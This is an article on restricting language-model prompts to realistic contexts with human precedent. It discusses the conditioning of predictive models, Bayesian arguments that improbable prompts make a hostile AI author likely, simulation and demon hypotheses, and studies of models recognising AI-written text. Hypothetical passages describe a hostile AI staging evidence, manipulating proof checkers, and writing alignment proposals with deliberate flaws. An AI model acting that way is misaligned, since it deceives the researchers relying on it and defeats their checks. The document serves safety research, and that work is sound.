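# Restricting imitator prompts to realistic contexts with real human precedent

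## Why the safety of an imitator depends on its prompt

Restricting prompts is a proposed safety measure for imitators, which are AI models trained to output what a human would write or do next in a given context. The people whose behaviour an imitator copies are its demonstrators. Large language models start out as imitators, trained to predict text written mostly by humans. An imitator is arguably about as safe as its demonstrators, but this argument is weaker when the prompt puts it in a context that no person has ever been in, such as the first page of a textbook from 2050, because there is no recorded behaviour to copy. Several proposals would therefore restrict prompts to contexts with human precedent, meaning that real people have been in them, or in relevantly similar ones, and left a record of what they did.

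### Prediction and conditioning

Developers train a language model by splitting a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), feeding the text to the model in stretches, and adjusting the model's parameters to give more probability to the token that came next. To generate text, software draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. A prompt is the context a user supplies at the start.

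*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a pretrained language model as a predictor of which text would come next in the world its training data came from. It compares the training data to the output of a camera, where the camera is the whole process that turns events in the world into a training set, including what people put on the internet and how it is scraped and filtered. Prompting conditions the model on the observation that a certain text $x$ exists, and the user then samples a continuation $y$ from $p(y\mid x)$.

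To predict well from a given text, a model has to infer what state of the world most likely produced it. If someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was very probably in the ground yesterday. What a text implies also depends on what the model has already learned. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a report that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he moved for family reasons, while one trained on data showing that he grew up there might infer that there was an earthquake.

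A prompt always conditions an imitator on an observation. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional and illustrate it with a camera watching a diamond in a vault. One can condition on the camera showing a diamond, but not on the diamond being there, since the camera would show the same thing if a thief had put a picture in front of the lens. Similarly, a prompt laid out like a *New York Times* article does not establish that the newspaper published it, even with a web address at the top, because somebody could have faked the address too. Writing "the following proof is correct" into a prompt establishes only that these words appear above a proof.

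### The case that imitators are safe

Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025) gives the plainest version of what can be called the human-level ceiling argument: a good imitator of humans will do nothing far beyond what humans do, so it is about as safe as they are. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would then accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation, easy to distinguish from a human, whereas an advanced imitator will probably imitate well. Training pushes the imitator towards being indistinguishable from humans, which Cohen and Hutter consider a safe target in itself. They put the burden of proof on anyone who expects disaster, and spend most of the paper rebutting six accounts of how one might happen.

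One of the six is about a prompt that reads like the origin story of a superintelligence, which the model might act out by continuing it. Cohen and Hutter answer that the model would be imitating a human author writing that story. The author doesn't know how to take over the world, so the continuation will describe a conquest in outline but contain no plan that would work. This is a good reply as long as a human author remains the best explanation of the text. Much of the argument therefore depends on who or what is most likely to be writing the text, which the prompt largely determines.

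Grilo (2024) shared a preprint of the paper for discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a post also titled *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Matthew Barnett commented that he agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. He wrote that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, which is little evidence about who would if they could, since we have "zero data" on people with such power. Grilo replied that people tend to gain power slowly, that most lose interest in more wealth well before they could threaten anyone, and that the great majority would not want extinction in any case. Barnett was also fairly confident that most people would not want extinction, but he called this an extrapolation beyond direct experience rather than a finding backed by thousands of years of history. He thought imitators were safe for a different reason,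 which was that he doubted they would become powerful enough to matter.

Barnett's logic seems right. We can check a claim about what a human would do in contexts where humans have acted and left evidence of what they did. In other contexts the claim is itself a guess, and an imitator's output is only an estimate of that guess.

Other critics doubt the ceiling itself. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out that a language model learns from nearly everything people have written, so it can combine knowledge that no individual has. (Michael Cohen is an author of both papers.) It can also run fast searches with outside tools and work as many copies that exchange information far more quickly than people can talk. Bengio and colleagues add that a prompt tends to make the model imitate one particular type of person from the training data,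 who may not be benevolent. Geoffrey Miller made this point more bluntly in the forum thread, writing that some people want human extinction and an imitator could copy them. Human precedent is therefore not enough for safety, because swindlers and fanatics have left plenty of records too. But where precedent exists, someone can at least compare the model's output with what people did.

### What training leaves open

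The difficulty has an exact form. The probability of $A$ given $B$ is

$$P(A\mid B)=\frac{P(A\cap B)}{P(B)},$$

and, as *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (2026) stresses, this is defined only when $B$ has positive probability. Otherwise the right-hand side is zero divided by zero. For language models, write $p$ for the distribution the training text came from and $q$ for the model. The average loss that training tries to reduce is

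$$L(q)=\sum_x p(x)\Big[H\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,q(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty about what comes next that no model can remove, and the KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's predictions in context $x$ depart from the true ones. Each context has weight $p(x)$. If a context never occurs, its weight is zero, and the model's predictions there don't affect the loss. If it occurs once in a trillion contexts, predictions that are wrong by 20 nats, a very large error, raise the average loss by 0.00000000002 nats. The support of the training distribution is the set of contexts to which it gives non-negligible probability. Outside the support, the loss barely constrains the model's predictions, but the software still returns a fluent continuation because $q$ assigns probabilities after any string.

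Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested this on a toy language in which every string is a run of a's followed by an equal number of b's. The language has two rules, that the counts match and that no a follows a b. They trained a Transformer (the standard language-model architecture) on such strings and then prompted it with openings like "abaa", which break the second rule and so have probability zero in training. The model still made the counts match in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs, compared with none before training. They then trained two more models with an extra objective, one using helpful examples and the other poisoned ones. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, but their behaviour on the impossible prompts differed widely. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training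 method to settle on some solutions over others. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) extends this work to other formal languages and examines the role of architecture.

An example with a two-letter language is weak evidence of how often a large model goes wrong, but it does show that no test score, however good, can settle whether a model will. Reizinger and colleagues also prove a version for prompts that are merely very rare. For one well-studied family of training distributions, they construct a model that is arbitrarily close to the true distribution but gives the wrong answer to long prompts made of worked examples. This proves that such models exist, but real language models do learn from examples in the prompt, which suggests that ordinary training doesn't usually produce them.

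Approximation doesn't always settle the undefined cases, because different series of possible events that approach the same impossible event can give different limits for the conditional probability. The textbook from 2050 poses a similar problem. Its continuation should be sober mathematics if we approach it through real textbooks, each a little more advanced than the last, but science fiction if we approach it through texts that carry a future date. The training data don't determine which approach is right, so the result depends on how the learner generalises.

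Bengio and colleagues meet the same problem in designing a Scientist AI, a system meant to estimate the probability of statements without imitating anyone. They want to ask it hypothetical questions, such as what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. If the hypothetical contradicts the training data, the conditional is undefined and any answer satisfies the training objective. They worry that a hidden goal inside the system could then determine the answer, so they propose keeping questions consistent with the data. This is a much weaker requirement than human precedent, because a textbook from 2050 has no precedent but doesn't contradict the data. A reasoner with a broad enough prior has a definite answer even for that textbook, but the answer comes almost entirely from the prior, and there is no record of human conduct to check it against.

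*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies an imitator that is an ideal reasoner. It keeps every computable hypothesis about its demonstrators and weights each by simplicity and fit to the data. For any hypothesis and any event that has not yet happened, there is a twin hypothesis that makes identical predictions until the event and quite different ones afterwards. No data so far can separate the two. Only the twin's extra length counts against it, and that extra length is small if the event and the new behaviour are simple to describe. So in a new situation, even an ideal reasoner must give real credence to actions its demonstrators would never take. More data helps very slowly, because the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues see a practical parallel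 in self-driving cars, whose developers keep running into new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### Two prompts

The discussion below uses two example prompts. Prompt A is the opening of a working researcher's notes, written this week, on one bounded problem. Prompt B is the opening of a document that presents a full solution to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what their designers intend.

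The exact wording of prompt A has almost certainly never occurred, but the same is true of nearly any prompt longer than a few sentences. The difference between A and B therefore depends on which contexts count as relevantly similar, not on the literal probability of each prompt. By any reasonable standard, A resembles many real contexts. Researchers have worked on bounded problems countless times and left notebooks, drafts and forum threads that include their false starts. A model that generalises sensibly can draw on these closely similar examples, and a reader can judge whether the output looks like a competent person's week of work.

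Prompt B is harder to classify. It has precedent as a prompt for a document that claims to solve alignment, since people have written those, and the natural continuation is a confident text with a mistake in it. But the user wants a document that actually contains the solution, and no one has written one. Because the prompt is an observation conditional, the user cannot stipulate that the solution is correct. They can only add signs of correctness, such as glowing reviews or a date decades from now. Each addition makes an ordinary author less likely and leaves the model to infer who else might have produced the text, which could be a hostile AI. Prompting for an output better than any person or group could plausibly have produced in the situation described is superhuman conditioning, and it is hard to reconcile with the ceiling argument. Cohen and Hutter's reassurance holds only while the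 model imitates a human author, in which case its solution is no better than a human's.

### What the argument covers

All of this concerns models trained to predict. Today's leading assistants begin as predictors, but their developers then train them further by reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts a model towards outputs that score well. Cohen and colleagues describe the leading language models as RL agents penalised for straying from a purely predictive "base policy". Hubinger and colleagues think some fine-tuning of this kind may be another way of conditioning the original predictor, but they are unsure whether a model trained on human ratings still counts as predictive. Bengio and colleagues say goal-directedness typically enters during this later training, though they note that a pure predictor can also act in a goal-directed way if software keeps giving it a goal and carrying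 out its replies.

RL also makes the gaps in precedent more dangerous. A pure imitator that assigns a tiny probability to a terrible action will take it about that rarely, whereas an RL agent can seek it out if that action earns a high reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that, however safe the demonstrators were, after any simple unprecedented event some policies earn nearly the maximum reward while incurring only a small penalty for departing from the imitator. An agent could wait for such an event, so a realistic opening prompt would not keep it safe for long. Cohen and Hutter confine their reassurance to imitators and want regulators to treat long-term planning agents differently. Restricting the prompts of current assistants therefore addresses only the part of their behaviour that comes from prediction and leaves the rest to other safeguards.

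Developers could restrict an imitator in three ways. They could limit the situations that prompts describe, for example to the present day or to problems people have worked on. They could test each prompt and reject it if it is too improbable under the model or too easy to tell from a genuine document. Or they could restrict the reasoning so that each step is one a person might have taken, as in cognitive emulation, a proposal from the AI company Conjecture.

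## How an improbable prompt changes whom the model predicts

An imitator's output depends partly on what the model infers about where the prompt came from. Let $s$ be a possible source of the text $x$, such as a working researcher, a novelist or another AI. An ideal predictor continues the text according to

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_s p(s\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,s),\qquad p(s\mid x)\propto p(x\mid s)\,p(s).$$

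The model predicts a mixture of what each possible source of the prompt would write next. It weights each source by how common the source is and how likely it was to produce the prompt. Prompt A, the researcher's notes, fits so many real researchers that other sources get little weight. Prompt B, the full solution to AI alignment, fits no human source well, so a source that is very rare overall can still get most of the weight.

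Jermyn (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models*, works through a case like prompt B. A user prompts a model with an interview in which Alice calls herself the world's best alignment researcher, and her answers do well on a benchmark. The model might be predicting a brilliant and helpful researcher, an overconfident person who got lucky, or a hostile AI that is playing along until it can take over. The user can make the lucky person less likely by adding 132 theorems with Alice's proofs, but if people have already proved them, her proofs can't show that she is much better than the best humans. Jermyn therefore tries 47 open problems, with solutions that three proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers have confirmed. But if Alice is a hostile AI, she could have taken over the world and manipulated the checkers, so the extra evidence makes the lucky person less likely but doesn't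 rule against the hostile AI. As a partial remedy, Jermyn proposes asking Alice for some of the proofs and checking them independently.

The malign-author hypothesis is the model's hypothesis that a hostile AI, not a person, produced or staged the prompt. A hostile AI is the most worrying possible source, but several others are more common.

### Fiction, prompts and the model's own output

The most ordinary alternative is that the text is a joke or a story. Hubinger and colleagues note that the title "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would suit an April Fools' post as well as a serious book. They suggest adding observations that a parody would not produce. The prompt could show the post staying up for several days other than 1 April, reliable outlets covering it, and researchers endorsing it with cryptographic signatures. They expect this to solve the problem in the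 long run. However, each added detail makes the whole prompt less probable as a record of real events, which matters for the stranger sources below.

The true source of prompt B is an experimenter who wants something from the model, and a capable model may infer this. It might then continue with what the experimenter would have typed next, which would be more of the prompt rather than a solution. One response is to make prompts that the model cannot distinguish from real documents. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this can work, because some things are much easier to check than to fake. Their example is the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge. Anyone can multiply two proposed factors to check them, but finding the right ones is extremely hard. The researchers would prefer a model that identifies the prompt as artificial and still predicts what would follow if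 the observation were real. They are unsure whether training will produce this behaviour, but expect developers to work on it for commercial reasons, since a model that only extends prompts is of little use.

The model can also end up predicting itself instead of a human, even if the opening prompt was realistic. After a few pages of output, most of the context is the model's own writing, and the model may be better at recognising its own text than at writing text that passes for human. Once it is predicting itself, any continuation is a correct prediction, so it becomes very hard to guarantee anything about the output. Checking only the opening prompt does not prevent this.

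A related problem arises if the model infers that people read its predictions and act on them. Suppose investors use a model to forecast a share price. A forecast that the price will fall could cause a sell-off that makes the forecast true, and other forecasts might also be self-fulfilling. Training doesn't determine which of these forecasts the model will give, because its predictions never influenced its training data. A user could condition on nobody reading the forecast, but people are unlikely to ignore a powerful predictor, so this condition is improbable and makes stranger explanations of the prompt more likely.

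### Another AI as the author

Hubinger and colleagues use chess to illustrate how a model might infer that an AI wrote a text. In 1990, the best explanation of an exceptionally strong game was that exceptional human players had played it. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game was almost certainly the work of a computer. The same moves could therefore point to a different player depending on the year. Similarly, a level of quality that once pointed to a gifted person may point to an AI a few years later, despite the human precedent, both because AIs have improved and because they write a growing share of all text.

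Hubinger and colleagues also report a small example in which text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3.5, wrote a bland essay titled "The future of AI" and ended it with a byline crediting an AI writer. When they put the byline at the start, the model named the author as Sophia. The model may have assigned more probability to an AI author as its own text accumulated. But they acknowledge that bylines at the end of an article may simply be more common for AI authors, and that fine-tuning may have biased the model towards calling itself an AI.

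Recent models are far better at this inference. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave models one document at a time, without tools or reference texts, and asked whether a human or an AI had written the prose and whether a human or an AI had come up with the ideas. GPT-4o, from 2024, got both answers right for 27% of a sample of 860 documents, while Claude Fable 5.2 did so for 91%. Across 61 models, this accuracy correlated with general capability ($r=0.94$). Claude Opus 5.5 could also name the right company for 98% of texts written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

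Dates played a part, as they do in the chess example. In 9.5% of cases, Opus 5.5's explanations of fully human texts cited a date in the text as evidence that the text predated language models. When Opus 5.5 used this argument on AI prose that expressed a human's ideas, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80.3% to 35.4%. But when Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, the three strongest models they tested this way changed at most four verdicts each, no more than when the same prompt was rerun. For these models, the writing was evidently much stronger evidence than the date, so putting an old date on a constructed prompt may do little to hide where it came from.

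These are explicit verdicts from models further trained as assistants, so they don't show that a model that recognises an AI author will continue the text as that AI would. The experiment also used documents such as essays, reviews, news and fiction, rather than work better than any person could produce, so it isn't evidence of how a model would account for a real solution to alignment.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives a reason to distinguish a model's verdict on who wrote a text from how it continues that text. The study used German texts to compare six open-weight base models, which have only been pretrained, with their further-trained versions. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations separated human from AI writing well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Further training made the answers worse on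 average. In a pilot with short chat messages, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 labelled at most 7% and 14% of their own messages as AI-written. Desai and colleagues used newer models and documents that averaged 751 words, which may explain much of the difference in results. Still, a model can carry information about a text's source that its answers don't reveal, and that information might affect a continuation even when the model, if asked, would say that a human wrote the text.

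Laubrock also tested how models combine such evidence with a prior. When the prompt stated what share of the texts came from an AI, base models adjusted their answers less than Bayes' rule requires, and most of the further-trained models adjusted theirs more than it requires. Calculations that treat a model as an ideal reasoner therefore only roughly predict what real models do.

### The floor argument

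Hubinger and colleagues use such a calculation to argue that there is a limit to how improbable a prompt can safely be. Let $E$ be the observation that the prompt conditions on. Let $M$ be the hypothesis that a hostile AI able to stage observations already exists, and $H$ the hypothesis that there is no such AI and that any text comes about through people. If these are the only possibilities, Bayes' rule gives

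$$P(M\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid M)\,P(M)}{P(E\mid M)\,P(M)+P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}.$$

Now suppose the AI knows what people will put in their prompts and arranges the world to match. Then $P(E\mid M)$ is close to 1, and

$$P(M\mid E)=\frac{P(M)}{P(M)+P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}.$$

The table takes $P(M)=10^{-6}$ and $P(H)$ close to 1. The numbers are purely illustrative, since nobody has measured these probabilities in a real model.

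| Probability of the observation without a hostile AI, $P(E\mid H)$ | Probability of a hostile AI given the observation, $P(M\mid E)$ |
|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | about 0.0001 |
| $10^{-4}$ | about 0.01 |
| $10^{-6}$ | about 0.5 |
| $10^{-8}$ | about 0.99 |

A one-in-a-hundred observation leaves the hostile AI very unlikely, while a one-in-a-hundred-million observation makes it almost certain. The odds are even when $P(E\mid H)$ is about equal to $P(M)$, so the model's prior probability of a hostile AI limits how improbable a prompt can be. More reassuring detail doesn't help, because the AI could have staged that as well. Conditioning on a world without AI has the same limit, since the user can only supply observations that suggest such a world.

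A model can predict a hostile AI even if its training data contains none, as long as it understands, as people do, that one could exist. Hubinger and colleagues infer that a model would start predicting such AIs before anyone had built one.

Splitting a hard request into easier steps doesn't avoid the floor if each step builds on the last. Suppose a user asks for a year of research, puts the result into a new prompt as if it had just appeared, and asks for another year. A year of research appearing overnight is less likely than the same research appearing over a year. With the numbers above, three independent steps, each with a probability of one in a hundred, would bring the odds to even. At some point the model may correctly infer that a predictive model wrote the research, but the predictive model it infers may not be a safe one.

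Separate runs that don't feed into each other stay above the floor but carry a different risk. If each run independently has a probability $p$ of predicting a hostile AI, a user can expect to meet one after about $1/p$ runs, or 10,000 runs at $p=0.0001$. More runs add less risk when the results are strongly correlated. In the extreme case, whether the model attributes such prompts to hostile AIs is fixed in advance, so every run gives the same result.

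Lucassen (2022), in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, puts the argument in terms of odds, where conditioning on $E$ multiplies the odds of a hostile AI by $1/P(E\mid H)$. This allows a comparison with other plans. If $O(M)$ is the prior odds of a hostile AI and $O(S)$ the odds that some other plan would succeed, one should never use a prompt with

$$P(E\mid H)<O(M)\,O(S).$$

Below that point, the prompt is more likely to fail than the alternative, even if every output from a human source succeeded completely. With $O(M)=10^{-6}$ and an alternative with an even chance of success, the limit is $10^{-6}$. If the alternative has nine-to-one odds of success, the limit rises to $9\times10^{-6}$. Lucassen doubted that anyone would need to go near the limit and thought doing so would take extraordinary confidence in one's forecasts.

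In the discussion below Lucassen's post, Jermyn concluded that a prompt should use the least specific condition that works, and Lucassen tentatively agreed. This advice conflicts with the obvious way to rule out fiction, which is to add detail. The best details are probably those that would nearly always accompany the real thing and seldom accompany a parody, since they reduce the probability under $H$ only slightly.

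### How strong the assumptions are

The weakest step is $P(E\mid M)\approx 1$. As Lucassen states openly, it assumes an AI that wants to influence the people running the model, foresees what they will put in the prompt, and can stage it convincingly. $P(E\mid M)$ cannot be close to 1 for every prompt, because one world can match only one of several incompatible prompts, so their probabilities under $M$ add up to at most 1. The AI would have to guess which one the user will choose. Hubinger and colleagues accept in a footnote that the floor falls if the AI is less reliable than assumed. If $P(E\mid M)$ is $10^{-3}$ instead of 1, the probability of a hostile AI given the observation in the last row of the table is about 9%, not 99%.

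The same point explains why the argument doesn't apply to ordinary prompts. The exact wording of prompt A is extremely improbable, but it is about equally improbable whether or not a hostile AI exists, unless the AI foresaw every word, so the improbability cancels out. A prompt is evidence of a hostile AI only to the extent that such an AI explains the text better than people do, and a hostile AI explains a researcher's notes on a bounded problem no better.

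The prior $P(M)$ is the model's, not the user's. A user may think a condition is likely when the model has learned enough about the world to assign it almost no probability. The prompt is then closer to the floor than the user realises. Hubinger and colleagues expect the prior to be fairly high by the time anyone has a predictor this powerful, if only because the model would be uncertain about what other AI laboratories had built. They add that the approach works best in a world where hostile AIs are unlikely, which is also where it is least needed, because the model would seldom predict them there anyway.

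Commenters on Jermyn's post had an early dispute over these quantities. One worried that if a prompt described a world that had banned simulations, the most likely explanation might be that a hostile AI had taken over and was putting the world through "a bunch of weird dances" so that people would simulate it. Another replied that a model's prior comes from its vast training data, and asked why this story should be more likely than people having done something odd. This is a good question, because people often do odd things and the training data contains many examples.

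Hubinger and colleagues similarly concede in another footnote that a model asked for extraordinarily good alignment research in the present might infer a world where the field is further along, and predict what researchers there would write. This raises $P(E\mid H)$, because $H$ covers every world without a hostile AI, not only the user's. Suppose the model gives a probability of $10^{-3}$ to the field being much more advanced than the user knows, and that such a world would produce the text one time in ten. Then $P(E\mid H)$ is at least $10^{-4}$, and a hostile AI has a probability of at most about 1%. The floor still exists, but many prompts that look hopeless in our world may be well above it. Asking for the work of a better-funded field is probably much safer than asking for a feat that no human society could manage, because only the first has many plausible human explanations.

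### Simulations and the Cartesian demon

Something other than a hostile AI on Earth could also stage a prompt. If a video in the prompt subtly breaks the laws of physics, the model may infer that it comes from an animated film. Even a consistent prompt can cause problems if the people in it have reason to think they are simulated. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a company that bases its decisions on a predicted interview with Bill Gates. The predicted Gates might notice that someone is using his answers to run a company, conclude that he is in a simulation, and act on that belief in ways that are hard to foresee. Hubinger and colleagues suggest using conditions that are plausible in the real world and would not make the predicted people suspicious, which is close to requiring human precedent.

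A larger worry, which Hubinger and colleagues call anthropic capture, is that the model may come to treat its training data as the product of a simulation. It might then predict that whoever runs the simulation will suddenly change the world. An improbable prompt raises the model's probability that it is in a simulation, because convenient events, such as a lucky result from a random number generator, are easy to arrange in one. The model's prior for being in a simulation therefore sets a second minimum level of risk, which users cannot lower by prompting, since anything they describe could be simulated too. Hubinger and colleagues think the remedy is a model that predicts one specific physical process, in which people on Earth write text and others collect it. Such a model has no reason to predict what a simulator would show, whereas one that considers every possible origin for its data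 might.

Christiano (2016) proposed a version of this worry that Cohen and Hutter call the Cartesian Demon Argument, after Descartes' idea that a demon might be feeding him all his experiences. A good predictor considers many explanations of its data, including that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting it in case a predictor somewhere is being used to explain exactly those observations. These beings would broadcast accurate human behaviour until the predictor gave this explanation enough weight, then insert a well-timed, deliberate error. The predictor would repeat the error, leading people to build an AI that serves the beings. This explanation is simple to describe, so a predictor that favours simple explanations might give it substantial weight. Christiano considers the argument only possibly correct for the AI systems people will actually build.

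Cohen and Hutter reply that the explanation isn't simple enough. The beings would have to pick our world from a range of important and exploitable worlds, and then pick the right place in it to copy. But a predictor could model its data as coming directly from a world in that range. This explanation is the same except that it leaves out the beings, so it should be simpler. Specifying where in the world the data comes from takes as much information either way. Cohen and Hutter add that if the demon were the simpler explanation, we ought to believe it about our own lives.

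This reply is persuasive for ordinary data, but an improbable prompt can weaken it. Suppose the beings take 40 extra bits to describe and each bit halves the prior, so that they start at a probability of about $10^{-12}$. If they were certain to stage a prompt that otherwise has a probability of $10^{-8}$, seeing that prompt would raise their probability to about $10^{-4}$, which is still small. The reply doesn't apply to a hostile AI on Earth, which needs no broadcasters and whose plausibility depends on ordinary facts about technology. It also doesn't rule out the twin hypotheses that Cohen, Bengio and colleagues describe, which match the data until some new event and then diverge without any intelligent being causing it.

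Cohen and Hutter call the worry about a superintelligence's origin story the Character Destiny Argument and trace it to Branwen (2022), who thought the scenario worth discussing but not likely. They add that a model has no reason to infer that it is inside such a story unless someone deliberately starts one. Their main reply, that the model would only be imitating a human author, doesn't apply to the floor argument, in which the model has inferred that no human wrote the text and so is predicting the AI itself rather than a novelist's idea of one.

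A model that is predicting something cleverer than itself still cannot produce a plan beyond its own competence, which limits the damage. But Hubinger and colleagues argue that it would be unwise to take advice from even a human researcher who was doing their best to act exactly as a hostile superintelligence would. A model of modest ability may be unable to design a takeover but still able to write an alignment proposal with a deliberate flaw.

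### When no author fits

Given a very strange prompt, the model may fail to settle on a coherent source and predict it well, though every argument so far assumes that it will. An extraordinarily capable alignment researcher is a new context for a model trained on human text, and whatever lets the model imitate people may not extend to that context in a human-like way. The output could then be a mix of habits from training that doesn't reflect any single author, benevolent or hostile. The toy models that Reizinger and colleagues prompted with impossible strings behaved somewhat like this, since their behavior didn't depend on inferring who had written the strings.

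On this view, the formula for $P(M\mid E)$ is of little use for understanding real models, and the main danger is advice that sounds expert but is wrong in unpredictable places. Slightly rewording a prompt while describing the same situation should produce much the same advice if the model has inferred a definite author, but very different advice if its generalisation has broken down. Consistent advice would not show that the author was friendly, however, because a hostile AI could also be consistent.

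## Limiting prompts to the present, the past or text written by people

One way to keep an imitator close to human precedent is to limit the situations that its prompts describe. A user might set prompts in the present or in a time before capable AI, or use a model trained only on human writing. Interest in such limits grew partly out of a much bolder plan to prompt the model with a description of a world that had spent two thousand years on the problem.

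### A textbook from the year 4000

Besides the interviews with Alice, *Conditioning Generative Models* contains a prompt for what Jermyn calls patient research. In it, humanity bans research on machine learning capabilities in the year 2000. Chips with more than 10,000 transistors become controlled substances, computers run only software that someone has inspected and signed, and 2% of GDP goes to alignment research. This lasts for 2,000 years. People sometimes break the ban, but never build a system with human-level ability in any tested domain. In 4000, researchers publish a textbook on aligning superhuman AI, with proofs, and others spend a century checking it by machine and by hand. The prompt ends by introducing the textbook's contents, which the model must then write.

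The ban is meant to remove hostile AIs as possible authors, and the long timescale gives human researchers a chance to finish the work. Jermyn accepted that the world he described was improbable, since nobody knows how to specify a probable one in detail. He also recognized that 2,000 years might not be enough, in which case the most likely worlds fitting the prompt could be ones where somebody had built an AI anyway or the researchers were confused. He proposed sampling several textbooks from slightly different histories, comparing them, and running their proofs through checkers the user had built. This would probably catch careless errors, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that people don't know how to formally verify most of what they would want from a powerful AI, and a proof can be valid while its definition of "aligned" is wrong.

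The commenter who worried about a hostile AI putting the world through "weird dances" also argued more generally that a future that is very unlikely given today's world, which we assume is safe, gets more of its probability from other starting points, such as a world that a hostile AI took over some years ago. The commenter suspected that most of these starting points, though not all, are harmful and, assuming the worst, wanted to "only simulate worlds that are decently probable given today's state".

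Another commenter doubted that the invented history would do anything, because a model can't work through 2,000 years of events in detail. On this view, the history only sets the scene, and the prompt is no safer than a plain request for the textbook. Jermyn replied to related doubts that he was using "simulation" loosely, for a model that understands human thought well and the physical world only roughly. The objection still seems strong, because the training data contains plenty of invented histories but no research that took 2,000 years. The prompt therefore changes the setting of the text much more than it changes the knowledge available for writing it.

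Jermyn stopped conditioning on altered pasts in a follow-up post, *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* (2022). He worried that a model would rely too heavily on its training data. Given a history in which the industrial revolution never happened, for example, it might still describe a world with aeroplanes, because they are so common in that data. He therefore required every condition to concern events after the training data ends, which rules out a ban in 2000.

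### Asking for less

The strictest rule is to request nothing more advanced than what people would plausibly produce in the situation described. Hubinger and colleagues call this "ask for less". On this view, conditioning a pretrained model is safe only while the user wants abilities below human level. Prompt A, the researcher's notes on a bounded problem, easily meets this rule, but Prompt B, the full solution to alignment, breaks it as soon as the user adds evidence that the solution works.

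The rule allows hard questions but limits how good an answer the prompt can imply. A user can ask for a graduate student's notes on a famous open problem, since students do write such notes and usually get stuck. Putting a prize citation at the top of the notes would break the rule, because it implies that the student solved the problem.

"What people would plausibly produce" could mean the work of an ordinary person or that of the best research group anyone can imagine. Hubinger and colleagues hope that careful conditioning can move the safe limit from the first towards the second. They think that asking for work beyond what any conceivable human society could produce would almost guarantee that the model predicts an AI. A user applying the rule must choose a point between these limits, and the more advanced the work requested, the fewer people could have written it.

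Hubinger and colleagues also tried a small change of this kind in 2023. When they gave text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution and described what one might involve. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the title, referring to the Alignment Research Center, it wrote an introduction claiming that the report presented a full solution. The new title has better precedent because ARC is a real organisation that publishes reports, but it mainly made the text more confident. They acknowledge that they had elicited an article that claims to solve alignment, and that they could not tell whether it was the model's best attempt. Each result was a single sample from a fine-tuned model.

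A user can sometimes replace an impossible request with a difficult one. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking the model how people should condition predictive models, because humans are more likely to make progress on that question than to solve alignment fully. The user would still need some reason to think the answer came from a predicted human. The predicted researchers might also conclude that no safe method exists, which would be a bad result for a laboratory that had used up its lead over competitors to build the model.

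### The ordinary present

Limiting prompts to the ordinary present allows meeting notes, drafts, code reviews, forum threads and anything else people write in a normal week. The obvious drawback is that the output will be about as good as a normal week's work. A newer problem is that people no longer write all of these documents themselves.

Hubinger and colleagues expected the distribution of articles written by humans, even quite unusual ones, to be fairly safe, and said that this "absolutely cannot" be assumed of articles written by AI systems. In early 2023, a realistic prompt about the present came close to guaranteeing a human author. It no longer does. Suppose that a share $a$ of all documents of a certain kind comes from AI, and that the prompt is $r$ times as likely to appear in an AI document as in a human one. Then

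$$\frac{P(\text{AI author}\mid x)}{P(\text{human author}\mid x)}=\frac{a}{1-a}\,r.$$

If AI writes 20% of such documents and the prompt fits both kinds of author equally well, the probability of an AI author is 20%. If the prompt is so smooth and generic that an AI would be twice as likely as a human to write it, the probability rises to 33%. The 20% is invented, and the real share must differ greatly between, for example, product descriptions and handwritten laboratory notebooks, so the choice of document matters. False starts and references to a shared office help only if they are much more common in human documents of that kind than in AI ones.

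An AI author of this sort is usually an assistant that somebody asked for a draft, so the continuation is typically bland rather than dangerous. But Cohen and Hutter's argument applies to imitations of people, not of assistants. A prompt can now easily meet either the "present-day" or the "human" requirement without meeting the other.

### An imagined present or a predicted future

If a prompt set in the present isn't enough, the user can change one thing about the present. In Lucassen's example, the change is that everyone cooperates on alignment. The user writes fake press statements, news articles and research papers about the new consensus, then ends the prompt with the title of a paper that reviews the next ten years of research. The model should continue as if these documents had appeared in its training data.

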